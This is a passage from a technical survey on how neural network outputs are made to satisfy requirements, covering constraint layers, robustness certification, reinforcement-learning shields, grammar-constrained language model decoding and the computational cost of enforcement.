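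The requirement that an advisory not have the highest score isn't convex. With three advisories, the scores (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3) both keep the first from being highest, but their average, (2, 1.5, 1.5), doesn't. Mell and colleagues therefore required a dangerous advisory to have the lowest score, which is stricter but convex. They needed 30 predictors, and although these shared their early layers, the network still grew from 270 to 2,880 nodes. Violations fell from about 0.2% of inputs to zero on both datasets, while accuracy fell from 96.87% to 96.69% on one and rose from 93.89% to 94.78% on the other.

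### Reordering aircraft advisories

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) handles rules about the order of scores without making them convex. Its main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers compressed a two-gigabyte table of advisories into 45 small networks. Each network takes the distance and direction of another aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no change is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

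Earlier researchers wrote ten safety rules for these networks, nine of which concern only the order of the scores. Under one of them, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The order below the top score matters because the system allows for imprecise sensors by averaging each advisory's scores over several possible situations before it chooses an advisory.

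Suppose the condition holds and the network gives these scores:

| Advisory | Raw score | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The rule is an "or", because "clear of conflict" has to beat at least one of the other four advisories. In this example, the layer satisfies it by putting "clear of conflict" above "weak right". It then lists the advisories in an order consistent with this, keeping the network's top-scoring advisory first: weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. Finally, it assigns the original scores to this list from highest to lowest. Putting "clear of conflict" above "strong left" would have been a smaller correction, swapping only the two lowest scores.

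With several rules, the layer draws an arrow from each advisory that must score higher to the one that must score lower. The conditions contradict each other exactly when the arrows form a loop. The layer tries the alternatives in the "or"s, starting with those that let the network's top advisory stay on top, until it finds one without a loop. If every alternative has a loop, the allowed set is empty for that input and the layer gives no prediction. The region where this happens can be very small. For example, if one rule applies when a reading is at most 0.5 and an opposite rule applies when it is at least 0.5, they conflict only when the reading is exactly 0.5.

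Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top class whenever some allowed order has that class on top. So if the rules never exclude the correct class, the layer never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The theorem doesn't specify what should replace a top class that the rules forbid. For example, another ACAS Xu rule forbids "clear of conflict" from scoring highest when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but it doesn't specify which way to turn.

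Of the 45 original networks, 36 broke a rule somewhere, and with the layer all 45 comply. Their accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with about 94% for ART, which trains networks with a penalty that reaches zero only when the network provably complies. This comparison favors the layer because the original training data were not public, so the test labels came from the original networks. An accuracy of 100% therefore means only that the layer never changed the top advisory on the test points. The original networks never broke a rule at those points in a way that required such a change, so the test doesn't measure how good the layer's replacements are. Complying at each moment also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter.

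The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per prediction. Leino and colleagues also tried training with the layer in place, but this had no clear advantage over adding it afterwards.

### Letting a solver set the last weights

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) enforces requirements through the network's weights, so the trained network's outputs need no correction. The final layer computes weighted sums of the values from the layer before. The program uses the range of each input to calculate a range that must contain each of those values. A constraint solver then looks for final-layer weights that satisfy the requirement for every combination of values in these ranges and fit as many training examples as possible. Extra connections carry any inputs that the requirement mentions, such as a salary, directly to the final layer.

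Gradient descent trains the earlier layers as usual. Each step changes the ranges, so the guarantee is lost until the solver runs again. DeepSaDe therefore evaluates and saves the network only right after the solver successfully updates the last layer's weights. The guarantee holds only for the saved weights and for a stated range of inputs, normally the range in the training data, so DeepSaDe isn't a constraint layer.

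The table compares it with penalty training, or with an ordinary network for the digit task. The requirements were that predicted expenses stay below household income, with a separate cap on spending on going out; that applicants with a salary under $5,000 and no credit history get no loan; and that four predicted digits add up to more than 10.

| Task | Method | Compliant | Result | Training time |
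|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | Penalty | 93.5% | Squared error 30.5 | 4 minutes |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | Squared error 38.4 | 28 hours |
| Loans | Penalty | 100% | 80.2% correct | 45 seconds |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 80.0% correct | 7 minutes |
| Four digits | Ordinary network | 88.0% | 23.9% all correct | 54 minutes |
| | DeepSaDe | 100% | 6.6% all correct | 63 hours |

On loans, the penalty-trained network looks just as good, but for about 0.2% of the data points, a verifier found violations nearby. Still, a layer can enforce the loan rule with one "if" statement, and the expense rules are linear limits that depend on income. The solver is hard to justify where such a layer exists, unless predictions must run exactly as fast as an ordinary network's.

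### Conditions on what an image shows

None of these methods can enforce "if a pedestrian is present, do not accelerate" directly on camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A program can check simpler conditions, such as whether a distance is more than 10 metres. Goyal and colleagues leave out requirements that depend on recognising an object in an image, because finding the object is itself a prediction task.

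Designers can add a "pedestrian" label to the network's outputs and use the layer to enforce "not pedestrian, or not accelerate". If the image shows a pedestrian but the network scores that label at only 0.2, the layer still allows the car to accelerate. The prediction "no pedestrian, accelerate" satisfies the requirement, but the car breaks the rule the designers intended, which was not to accelerate when a pedestrian is present.

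The layer still guarantees that the pedestrian label is off whenever the car accelerates, so the car can accelerate with a pedestrian present only if the network has missed the pedestrian. If 30% of images show pedestrians and the network misses 2% of those, the car breaks the intended rule in at most 0.6% of images. Lowering the label's threshold reduces this figure but makes the car fail to accelerate more often when no pedestrian is present.

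A layer that settles "accelerate" before "pedestrian", as CCN+ might, would resolve a conflict between them by removing the "pedestrian" label. To prevent this, the designer has to put "pedestrian" earlier in the order or allow the layer to change only the action. Even then, training on the final action alone could give the "pedestrian" label the wrong meaning. Where possible, it is safer to use a measured condition instead, such as "if the radar detects any object within 20 metres, do not accelerate". This covers fewer situations, but the layer can check it without relying on the network.

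### Why a layer can't compare two inputs

Relational requirements fail for a different reason. The layer receives one raw output at a time, and its guarantee has to hold for every network. For any two raw outputs, some network produces the first at *x*₁ and the second at *x*₂. Let *O*(*x*) be the set of all outputs that the layer can return for the input *x*. Every output in *O*(*x*₁) must then satisfy the requirement when paired with any output in *O*(*x*₂).

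Robustness, in the form "two images that differ by at most ε get the same class", is a very strong condition to guarantee. If the layer could return either "stop" or "yield" for one image, no class for a neighbouring image would match both. Each image must therefore have only one possible class, and its neighbours must share it. Since a chain of small steps connects any two images, the layer has to return the same class for every image.

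The same argument applies to monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls when a certain input rises. For houses that differ only in floor area, every price the layer can return for 100 square metres must be no higher than every price it can return for 101, so the price ranges for different areas can't overlap except at their ends. Only countably many of these ranges can contain more than one price, because each range that does must contain a rational number that no other range contains. For almost every floor area, the layer must return a price fixed in advance, whatever the network computes.

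Some requirements that compare two inputs can still be guaranteed. A layer can keep any two predictions within 10 of each other by limiting every prediction to the range from 0 to 10. A program can also run the network more than once. If a fairness rule says that changing a yes-or-no attribute must not change a score, the program can compute the score for both values and return the average. This works because there are only two inputs to compare, but the program could not run the network on all of an image's infinitely many neighbours.

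A requirement that compares the input with a fixed, known input is a rule about one input. For example, Leino and colleagues' self-correcting layer enforced 500 rules of the form "near this point, predict the same class as at this point" on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The original network satisfied 328 of them. The rules apply only in the areas around those 500 points.

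### Monotone and slowly changing networks

Relational guarantees are possible if the network's design is restricted. In one kind of monotone network, every weight that a change in floor area passes through is positive or zero, and the activations, the functions between layers, never decrease. A larger area then can't lower any value on the way to the price. If the program computes each of these weights as e^θ, training can change θ freely without breaking the rule. Francobaldi and colleagues list several designs that restrict weights or activations. Restricting the weights alone can be too limiting. With the common activation max(0, *z*) and no negative weights anywhere, the price curve can't become less steep as area grows, so it can't level off for very large houses.

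For robustness, it is useful to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by a distance *d* moves the output by at most *L* × *d*. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, no layer amplifies a change, so the whole network also has a constant of at most 1.

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to build such networks. A penalty can push the weight matrices towards preserving distances, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A second way is to restrict the optimiser to distance-preserving matrices. The third, which most methods use, is to compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that never produces an amplifying matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is now a matrix of parameters. In two dimensions it always produces a rotation,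 which leaves distances unchanged. As with a constraint layer, the guarantee holds for every setting of the parameters, but this method constrains the whole network instead of only the output.

### A classifier that may abstain

Even if a bound limits how fast scores change, a small change in the input can still change the predicted class, because the top two scores can be almost equal. Every classifier that uses more than one class has boundaries where this happens. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) let the classifier abstain near these boundaries. They call their networks GloRo Nets.

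Let *yᵢ* be the score of class *i* and *Kᵢ* an upper bound on how fast that score can change. If *j* is the class with the highest score, the program adds an "abstain" score,

max over *i* ≠ *j* of *yᵢ* + (*Kᵢ* + *Kⱼ*) × ε,

and abstains if this is higher than *yⱼ*. Suppose a traffic sign scores 5.0 for "stop", 3.5 for "yield" and 1.0 for "speed limit", every *K* is 2, and ε is 0.3. The abstain score is 3.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.7, so the prediction is "stop". A change of up to 0.3 in the image can lower "stop" to 4.4 and raise "yield" to 4.1 at most, which isn't enough to change the class. If "yield" had scored 4.0, the abstain score would have been 5.2 and the program would have abstained.

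This check also guarantees that any two images within 2ε of each other get the same class, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. The image halfway between them is within ε of both. If the classifier abstains on neither, the underlying network must give the halfway image the same class as each of them, so their classes are equal.

The impossibility argument doesn't apply to GloRo Nets for two reasons. First, they can abstain, and abstaining is compatible with every class. Second, the bounds *Kᵢ* are computed from the network's weights, so the final step changes with the network, unlike a fixed constraint layer, which has no access to the weights.

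Training treats "abstain" as an extra class that is never correct, so the loss is lower when the network separates its scores and keeps the *K*s small. On handwritten digits, 63% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against changes of up to 1.58, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Certification takes almost no extra computation, because the program can compute the bounds once and reuse them for every image. A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong.

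A network's bound is the product of its layers' bounds, which can be much higher than the true value. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that a loose bound makes a GloRo Net reject more inputs than necessary. A bound that is too low is worse, because predictions that aren't robust get certified. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that this could happen with the published GloRo code. In an ordinary digit classifier, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely changes the true bound. The code then reported that 98.42% of test images were both classified correctly and certified as robust to input changes of size 1.58. The researchers found changes of that size that altered the class for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

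A second error made the certifier approve any output in which all scores were equal, and rounding could reduce the computed bound to zero when weights were very small. Power iteration, the usual way of estimating the bounds, doesn't guarantee an upper bound either. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses a sound method and exact fractions, and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny, although some rounding issues remain.

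### How far robustness guarantees reach

Certified accuracy on large image collections has improved but is still low. The largest network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion parameters and keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified 57.0% of images correctly and could certify 41.2% as correct and robust to changes of up to 36/255. The best earlier network in the paper's comparison, trained partly on artificially generated images, certified 40.7%. For changes of up to 1, a separately trained version of the LipNeXt network classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% before.

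These changes are small. A change of 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 256 levels. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it alters each value by less than a tenth of a level.

The approach also doesn't yet suit transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that themselves depend on the input, so no fixed Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Brau and colleagues describe replacements for standard attention that have such a constant, but they know of no transformer certified for input changes as large as convolutional networks can handle.

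### Searching for pairs that break the rule

*SMiLE* covers robustness, monotonicity and fairness with one method. It clips a complex network's internal values to lie between a lower and an upper limit, each given by a simple trainable function. A linear function then produces the output. A solver looks for two inputs that break the requirement, and it can ignore the complex network by considering every value between the limits. Training adjusts the weights using the pairs the solver finds. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network meets the requirement, because its values always lie between the limits.

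As with DeepSaDe, the guarantee applies only to the final weights. Training might end without a guarantee, but the solver can still give an upper limit on the size of the violation. In Francobaldi and colleagues' experiments, every final network was proved to comply.

The robustness task was to tell handwritten zeros from other digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. SMiLE's predictions were correct and certified for 90.6% of images, compared with 99.0% for CROWN-IBP, a method designed specifically for robustness. SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, while CROWN-IBP took 11.2 seconds because it has to compute new bounds for each image.

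In the fairness tests, the requirement limited how much a prediction could change when only a person's recorded race changed. The tests compared SMiLE with CertiFair, an earlier method that trains with a fairness penalty, on three datasets about repeat offending, law school admission and crime rates. SMiLE was more accurate on all three, and its predictions usually depended less on race. SMiLE's limit holds for every input in the stated range, whereas CertiFair gives no guarantee for individual predictions.

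## How are requirements enforced on actions and text produced step by step?

Robots choose actions and language models write text one step at a time, and each step limits the later ones. A layer therefore has to check both that the current step breaks no rule and that later steps can still satisfy the rules. Suppose a text can have at most three characters and must close every bracket it opens. The text "((" breaks no rule yet, but no third character can close both brackets, so the layer has to block the second opening bracket. CCN+ solves a similar problem within one prediction by working out in advance which early labels leave a valid choice for the later ones. Actions are harder to handle because the environment also affects what happens next.

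### Finding the states where safety can last

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn high rewards. An action shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of the requirements. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), adapting a method for other control systems. They compute the shield before training, from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment.

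For example, a robot near a cliff can move forward or back. It earns a reward for photographing the ice close to the edge, but its wheels may slip there when it turns back. The table shows where each action leads.

| State | Forward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Path | Base |
| Path | Ice | Base |
| Ice | Slide | Base or Slide |
| Slide | Fallen | Fallen |
| Fallen | Fallen | Fallen |

A check of the next state alone would forbid only the actions that lead directly to Fallen. The robot could still drive onto the ice and start to slide, and the check would then forbid both remaining actions.

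The shield's calculation works backwards from the violation. It first removes Fallen, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead to a removed state. Slide is removed next, because both its actions lead to Fallen. Ice follows, because "forward" leads to Slide and "back" might. Path stays because "back" leads to Base, and Base stays because the robot can remain there. These two states form the winning region, a term from game theory, because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst outcome. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region, so at Path the robot can only go back.

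Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another state in the region, so a robot that starts there never falls, whatever policy it has learned. The shield is in effect a constraint layer in which *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted actions in state *x*, and the backward calculation ensures that this set is never empty.

Some requirements span several steps, so the shield needs a memory. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield tracks the water level and the time since the last change, which gives a game with 602 states. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank from 94 litres to 100.

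This kind of shield can be built without knowing how likely the robot is to slip, but its model must include slipping as a possibility. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, so it may be much smaller than the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as its model allows. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could produce a violation after that action, whatever the agent did next.

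### Restricting choices or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it isn't permitted. At Path, a pre-shield would offer the robot only "back", while a post-shield would replace "forward" with "back" if the robot chose it.

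Post-shields work with any learning algorithm and with already trained agents, whereas pre-shields need an algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. But a post-shield makes it less clear what the agent should learn from a replaced action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the agent for the blocked choice or giving that choice the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the robot may learn that "forward" at Path is a fine way to return to base. With either option, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

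A blocked action also needs a replacement. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let users of their software, TempestPy, choose a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the agent values most. TempestPy connects shields to the standard Python tools for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a risk threshold, and the program calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training.

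In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents with pre-shields had only a few accidents and earned high rewards early on. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, and the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably. Both tests used small grid worlds, and TempestPy currently has to list every state of its model explicitly, which rules out large models.

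### Limiting the probability of a violation

The worst-case shield never lets the robot photograph the ice, however unlikely a slip is. If the designers know the wheels slip 10% of the time, they may prefer to accept some risk. TempestPy defines an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Going forward from Path has a risk of 0.1, because the robot can turn back from the ice at once. A shield with a risk threshold of 0.15 would permit this move.

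Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the threshold, but it limits only the risk of each action, not of the whole run. The shield lets the robot return to base and set out again any number of times. After ten trips, the probability that the robot has fallen is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If no action meets the threshold, as in Slide, TempestPy permits the least risky one.

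Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that the usual probabilistic shields don't bound the total risk. They also prove that no ordinary shield can both keep the total risk below a limit and permit every safe policy. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe door and a deadly one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one of the rooms is just within the limit, whichever room that is. To permit both such policies, a shield must permit the deadly door in each room, but then the agent can take it in whichever room it enters and die for certain. The shield can't distinguish these policies because it observes only the room the agent is in, not what the agent would have done in the other.

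One solution is for the agent to state in advance how it will divide the risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget, the probability of violation it is still allowed. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible outcome, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the two-room example, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right.

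The robot on the ice has a budget of 0.15. If it turns back, it must assign a budget of 1 to Slide, where a fall is certain, which leaves at most (0.15 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.056 for Base. A second trip would need a budget of 0.1, so the shield blocks it unless the robot chooses at random and the probability of going is low enough. The shield thus bounds the risk of the whole run. Every safe policy remains possible because the agent gives the shield information that ordinary shields don't have.

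A probabilistic guarantee assumes more about the environment than a worst-case one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees throughout training, but only if the probabilities that matter for safety are known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate them from trials and compute the shield for the worst values consistent with the data. For example, if the robot never slips in 20 trials, a shield that used the observed rate of zero would treat the ice as harmless, even though a 95% confidence interval includes slip probabilities of up to about 0.17, which is too high for a budget of 0.15.

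In their tests, shields based on observed rates often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate samples. The cautious shields met it but earned less reward, and with very few samples they sometimes couldn't be built. Even many trials can't prove that an outcome is impossible, so the method also needs a list of possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a trained network that estimates risk.

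A risk limit must also specify what it averages over. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, describe a plan that never breaks a limit in one situation but breaks it 10% of the time in another. If both are equally likely, the plan meets a 5% limit on average but is twice as risky as intended in the second situation. In their simulations, one method that limited average risk met its overall target but broke the rules at almost four times the intended rate in one scenario. They avoided this by using HardNet to restrict a policy to plans that a trained risk model accepts.

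### From a grammar to a mask

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A schema lists the fields of a document and the type of value each can hold, and software can translate a schema into a grammar.

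Suppose the only valid answers are "cat" and "cow". An automaton for this grammar has one state for each valid beginning (nothing, "c", "ca", "co") and an end state for complete answers. From the start, the tokens "c", "ca", "cat" and "cow" lead to one of these states, but "cart" and "dog" don't. The mask sets the probabilities of "cart" and "dog" to zero and scales up the rest. After "ca", it allows only "t". It allows the end-of-text token only in the end state.

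This calculation is the same as the shield's, except that there is no opponent. The model makes every move, so a state is acceptable if at least one path from it leads to a valid ending. Nested structures, such as brackets, can have any depth, so the program needs a parser that tracks which brackets are still open.

Much of the difficulty in practice comes from tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols, since one token can cover several symbols or only part of one. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that handling this badly can significantly reduce accuracy, probably because the mask makes the model write familiar text with unfamiliar tokens. Its method, DOMINO, adds little or no time and is often faster than unconstrained generation. Preparing the grammar can still be slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, made this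 step 17.71 times faster than existing methods without slowing the masking.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking guarantees that each token can lead to a valid string, but it ignores how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model begins with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and the only valid strings are "ax" and "by". The model writes "x" after "a" 1% of the time and "y" after "b" 90% of the time.

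| String | Model's own probability | With masking | Given that the string is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 90% | 9.1% |
| by | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 10% | 90.9% |

Both first letters can lead to a valid string, so the mask does not change their probabilities. Once the model has written "a", the mask forces it to write "x", although the model gave "x" a very low probability. The last column shows each string's original probability divided by 0.099, the total for both strings. The semantic probabilistic layer does the same for labels by normalising over all compliant labellings, but long texts have far too many possible strings to add up.

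Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with the language model Mixtral. When they asked it for a binary string that ends in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The share that ended in 1 fell to 30%, because after a first digit of 0, the model could only produce 00000.

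The correct procedure multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would then complete a valid string. This chance is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b", so the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "a" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "b". Masking in effect replaces every nonzero chance with 1.

Park, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the same assumption as masking and corrects it with each sample. If the first sample is "ax", the algorithm records that the chance of a valid continuation after "a" is only 0.01. The weights for the next sample are then 0.009 for "a" and 0.1 for "b", so "by" has a probability of 91.7%. Once the algorithm has also sampled "by", that probability becomes 90.9%, which is the correct value. Every output is valid, and with enough samples the distribution of outputs approaches the one in the table's last column.

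ASAp has to discover each kind of error separately. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this makes it slow when there are many. Rejection sampling also gives the right distribution but can take even longer. It would throw away about nine in ten strings in the "a" and "b" example, and far more with a strict grammar.

A quicker approach is to learn the correction beforehand. For each grammar, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, had a model write 1,000 texts without constraints and recorded which were valid. They trained a very small model, SHIM, to use the next token and the parser's current position to estimate the chance of a valid ending. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee still holds. By a standard distance measure, its distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, and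 about ten times closer than ASAp's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

The other option is to change the language model. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains it with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs. This is similar to how other networks train through a constraint layer. The model can then learn to avoid first tokens that lead to poor endings.

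### Does enforcement produce better code?

When language models write code in TypeScript, a widely used programming language, most compilation errors are type errors, typically something like passing text to a function that takes a number, rather than syntax errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) therefore extends masking to types, allowing a token only if the program with that token added can still become well-typed. In the paper's experiments, this cut compilation errors by more than half and consistently produced more programs that work.

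*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on the same six models and found the opposite for working programs. The table gives averages over ten runs on 159 programming problems, at the least random setting. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of weights. A program counts as unfinished if it is not complete within 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. Without constraints, at most 0.1% of programs were unfinished.

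| Model | Passes all tests, unconstrained | Passes all tests, constrained | Unfinished, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

The main cause seems to be that the type checker rejects many valid programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions defined later in the program. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of them. In one case, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. The mask blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but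 gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

Biagiola and colleagues' result is probably the more convincing of the two because they traced failures to individual programs like this one. They also trained two of the models to write programs that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen's constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, which is still below the unconstrained model's score.

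Constraints work better when the grammar covers the whole language. The same team asked models for configuration files in TOML, a simple format with lines such as `port = 80`, and counted how many exactly matched the correct file. They tested a complete grammar and a version that forbids the optional space before the equals sign.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
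|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the largest, which almost never made syntax errors. Strong models therefore benefit from such a mask mostly because of the guarantee itself. The missing space doesn't affect what a file can express, but it ruined the largest model's results, leaving 97% of its files unfinished. A handwritten grammar should allow the harmless variations that the model normally uses.

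### Valid syntax and unfinished text

A grammar can enforce the form of a TOML file but not the rule that no key may appear twice, because that depends on every key written so far. With the complete grammar, 6.6% of Qwen 2.5's files were still invalid. Without it, duplicate keys caused 66 errors in 1,000 files, the same share. A decoder could keep a list of used keys and mask them, but someone would have to add that rule separately. Valid syntax also doesn't guarantee correct values. For example, `port = 80` is a valid line even if the right port is 443.

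The guarantee can also fail if the model reaches its length limit before finishing the text. Masking ensures only that the text so far can be completed, and a document cut off in the middle is usually invalid even though every token in it was allowed. A mask can make such cutoffs more likely because it prevents the model from stopping until the document is complete. With the complete TOML grammar, Gemma 2 2B reached its limit of 512 tokens in 8.9% of files, whereas without constraints it always finished.

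Software that reads the output should therefore check that generation ended normally. A stricter solution adds the number of remaining tokens to the automaton's state and blocks any token that would leave too little room for the shortest valid ending. In the three-character example, this blocks the second bracket. The output is then always complete if any valid text fits within the limit, though the model may have to close a list before writing every item.

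## What does enforcement cost in computation and accuracy?

A token mask runs quickly because a parser can check whether a text that has followed the grammar so far can still end validly. Clauses over labels have no such quick check in general. Suppose a program could turn any set of clauses into a layer that returns a compliant prediction whenever one exists. Building that layer and running it on any raw output would then show whether the clauses contradict each other, because the result would fail to satisfy them only if no prediction could.

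Building and running the layer therefore solves the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), building and running can't both be quick for every set of clauses. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The designer can only choose when to do the slow part. CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) do it during compilation, before use, while DisjunctiveNet searches anew for every prediction.

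Many older estimates of how slow this part must be assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve clauses of three labels each grows exponentially with the number of labels. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in less than exponential time and also counts the solutions. Those estimates no longer hold, although less than exponential time can still grow faster than any polynomial. Nothing changes in practice for someone building a layer. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm the same week, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store.

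### One compliant output, the nearest one, or a sum over all

The difficulty of enforcement depends on what the layer has to compute. CCN+ needs one compliant output that respects its order, projection needs the nearest compliant output, and SPL needs the total probability of all compliant outputs. In the table, "easy" means a fast method exists, and "hard" means NP-hard, or #P-hard where the layer has to sum probabilities.

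| Requirements | Find one | Find the nearest | Sum over all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clauses | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Clauses with two labels each | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Hierarchy, one parent per class | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Hierarchy, several parents per class | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| One-to-one assignment | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Linear limits on numbers | Easy | Easy | Hard |

With two labels per clause, a program can find a compliant output by following implications. The clause "not red, or not green" means that if red is on, green must be off. The clauses contradict each other only if turning some label on forces it off and turning it off forces it on. Finding the compliant output nearest to the network's own is harder. If the clauses forbid certain pairs and the network switches every label on, the layer has to keep the largest group of labels that contains no forbidden pair. This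 is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Most of the requirements in ROAD-R forbid pairs, but with 41 labels a solver can still find the nearest output.

Hierarchies avoid this difficulty because their rules never forbid two labels from appearing together. Finding the nearest compliant labelling is a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Each label contributes a link weighted by the penalty for changing that label, and each rule contributes a link of infinite weight, so that the minimum cut never breaks a rule. In a tree, the sum is also easy to compute in one pass from the bottom to the top. When classes can have several parents, even counting the compliant labellings is #P-hard.

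Work done in advance doesn't always make the nearest compliant output quick to find. In one example, the labels are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ plus a "switch" label for every clause that three of the *x* labels can form. If a switch is on, its clause must hold. Finding some compliant output is easy, because turning every switch off meets every requirement. But the raw output might give 1 to the switches of some chosen clauses, 0 to the other switches and 0.5 to every *x*. The nearest compliant output then keeps all the chosen switches on exactly when some setting of the *x* labels satisfies all the chosen clauses.

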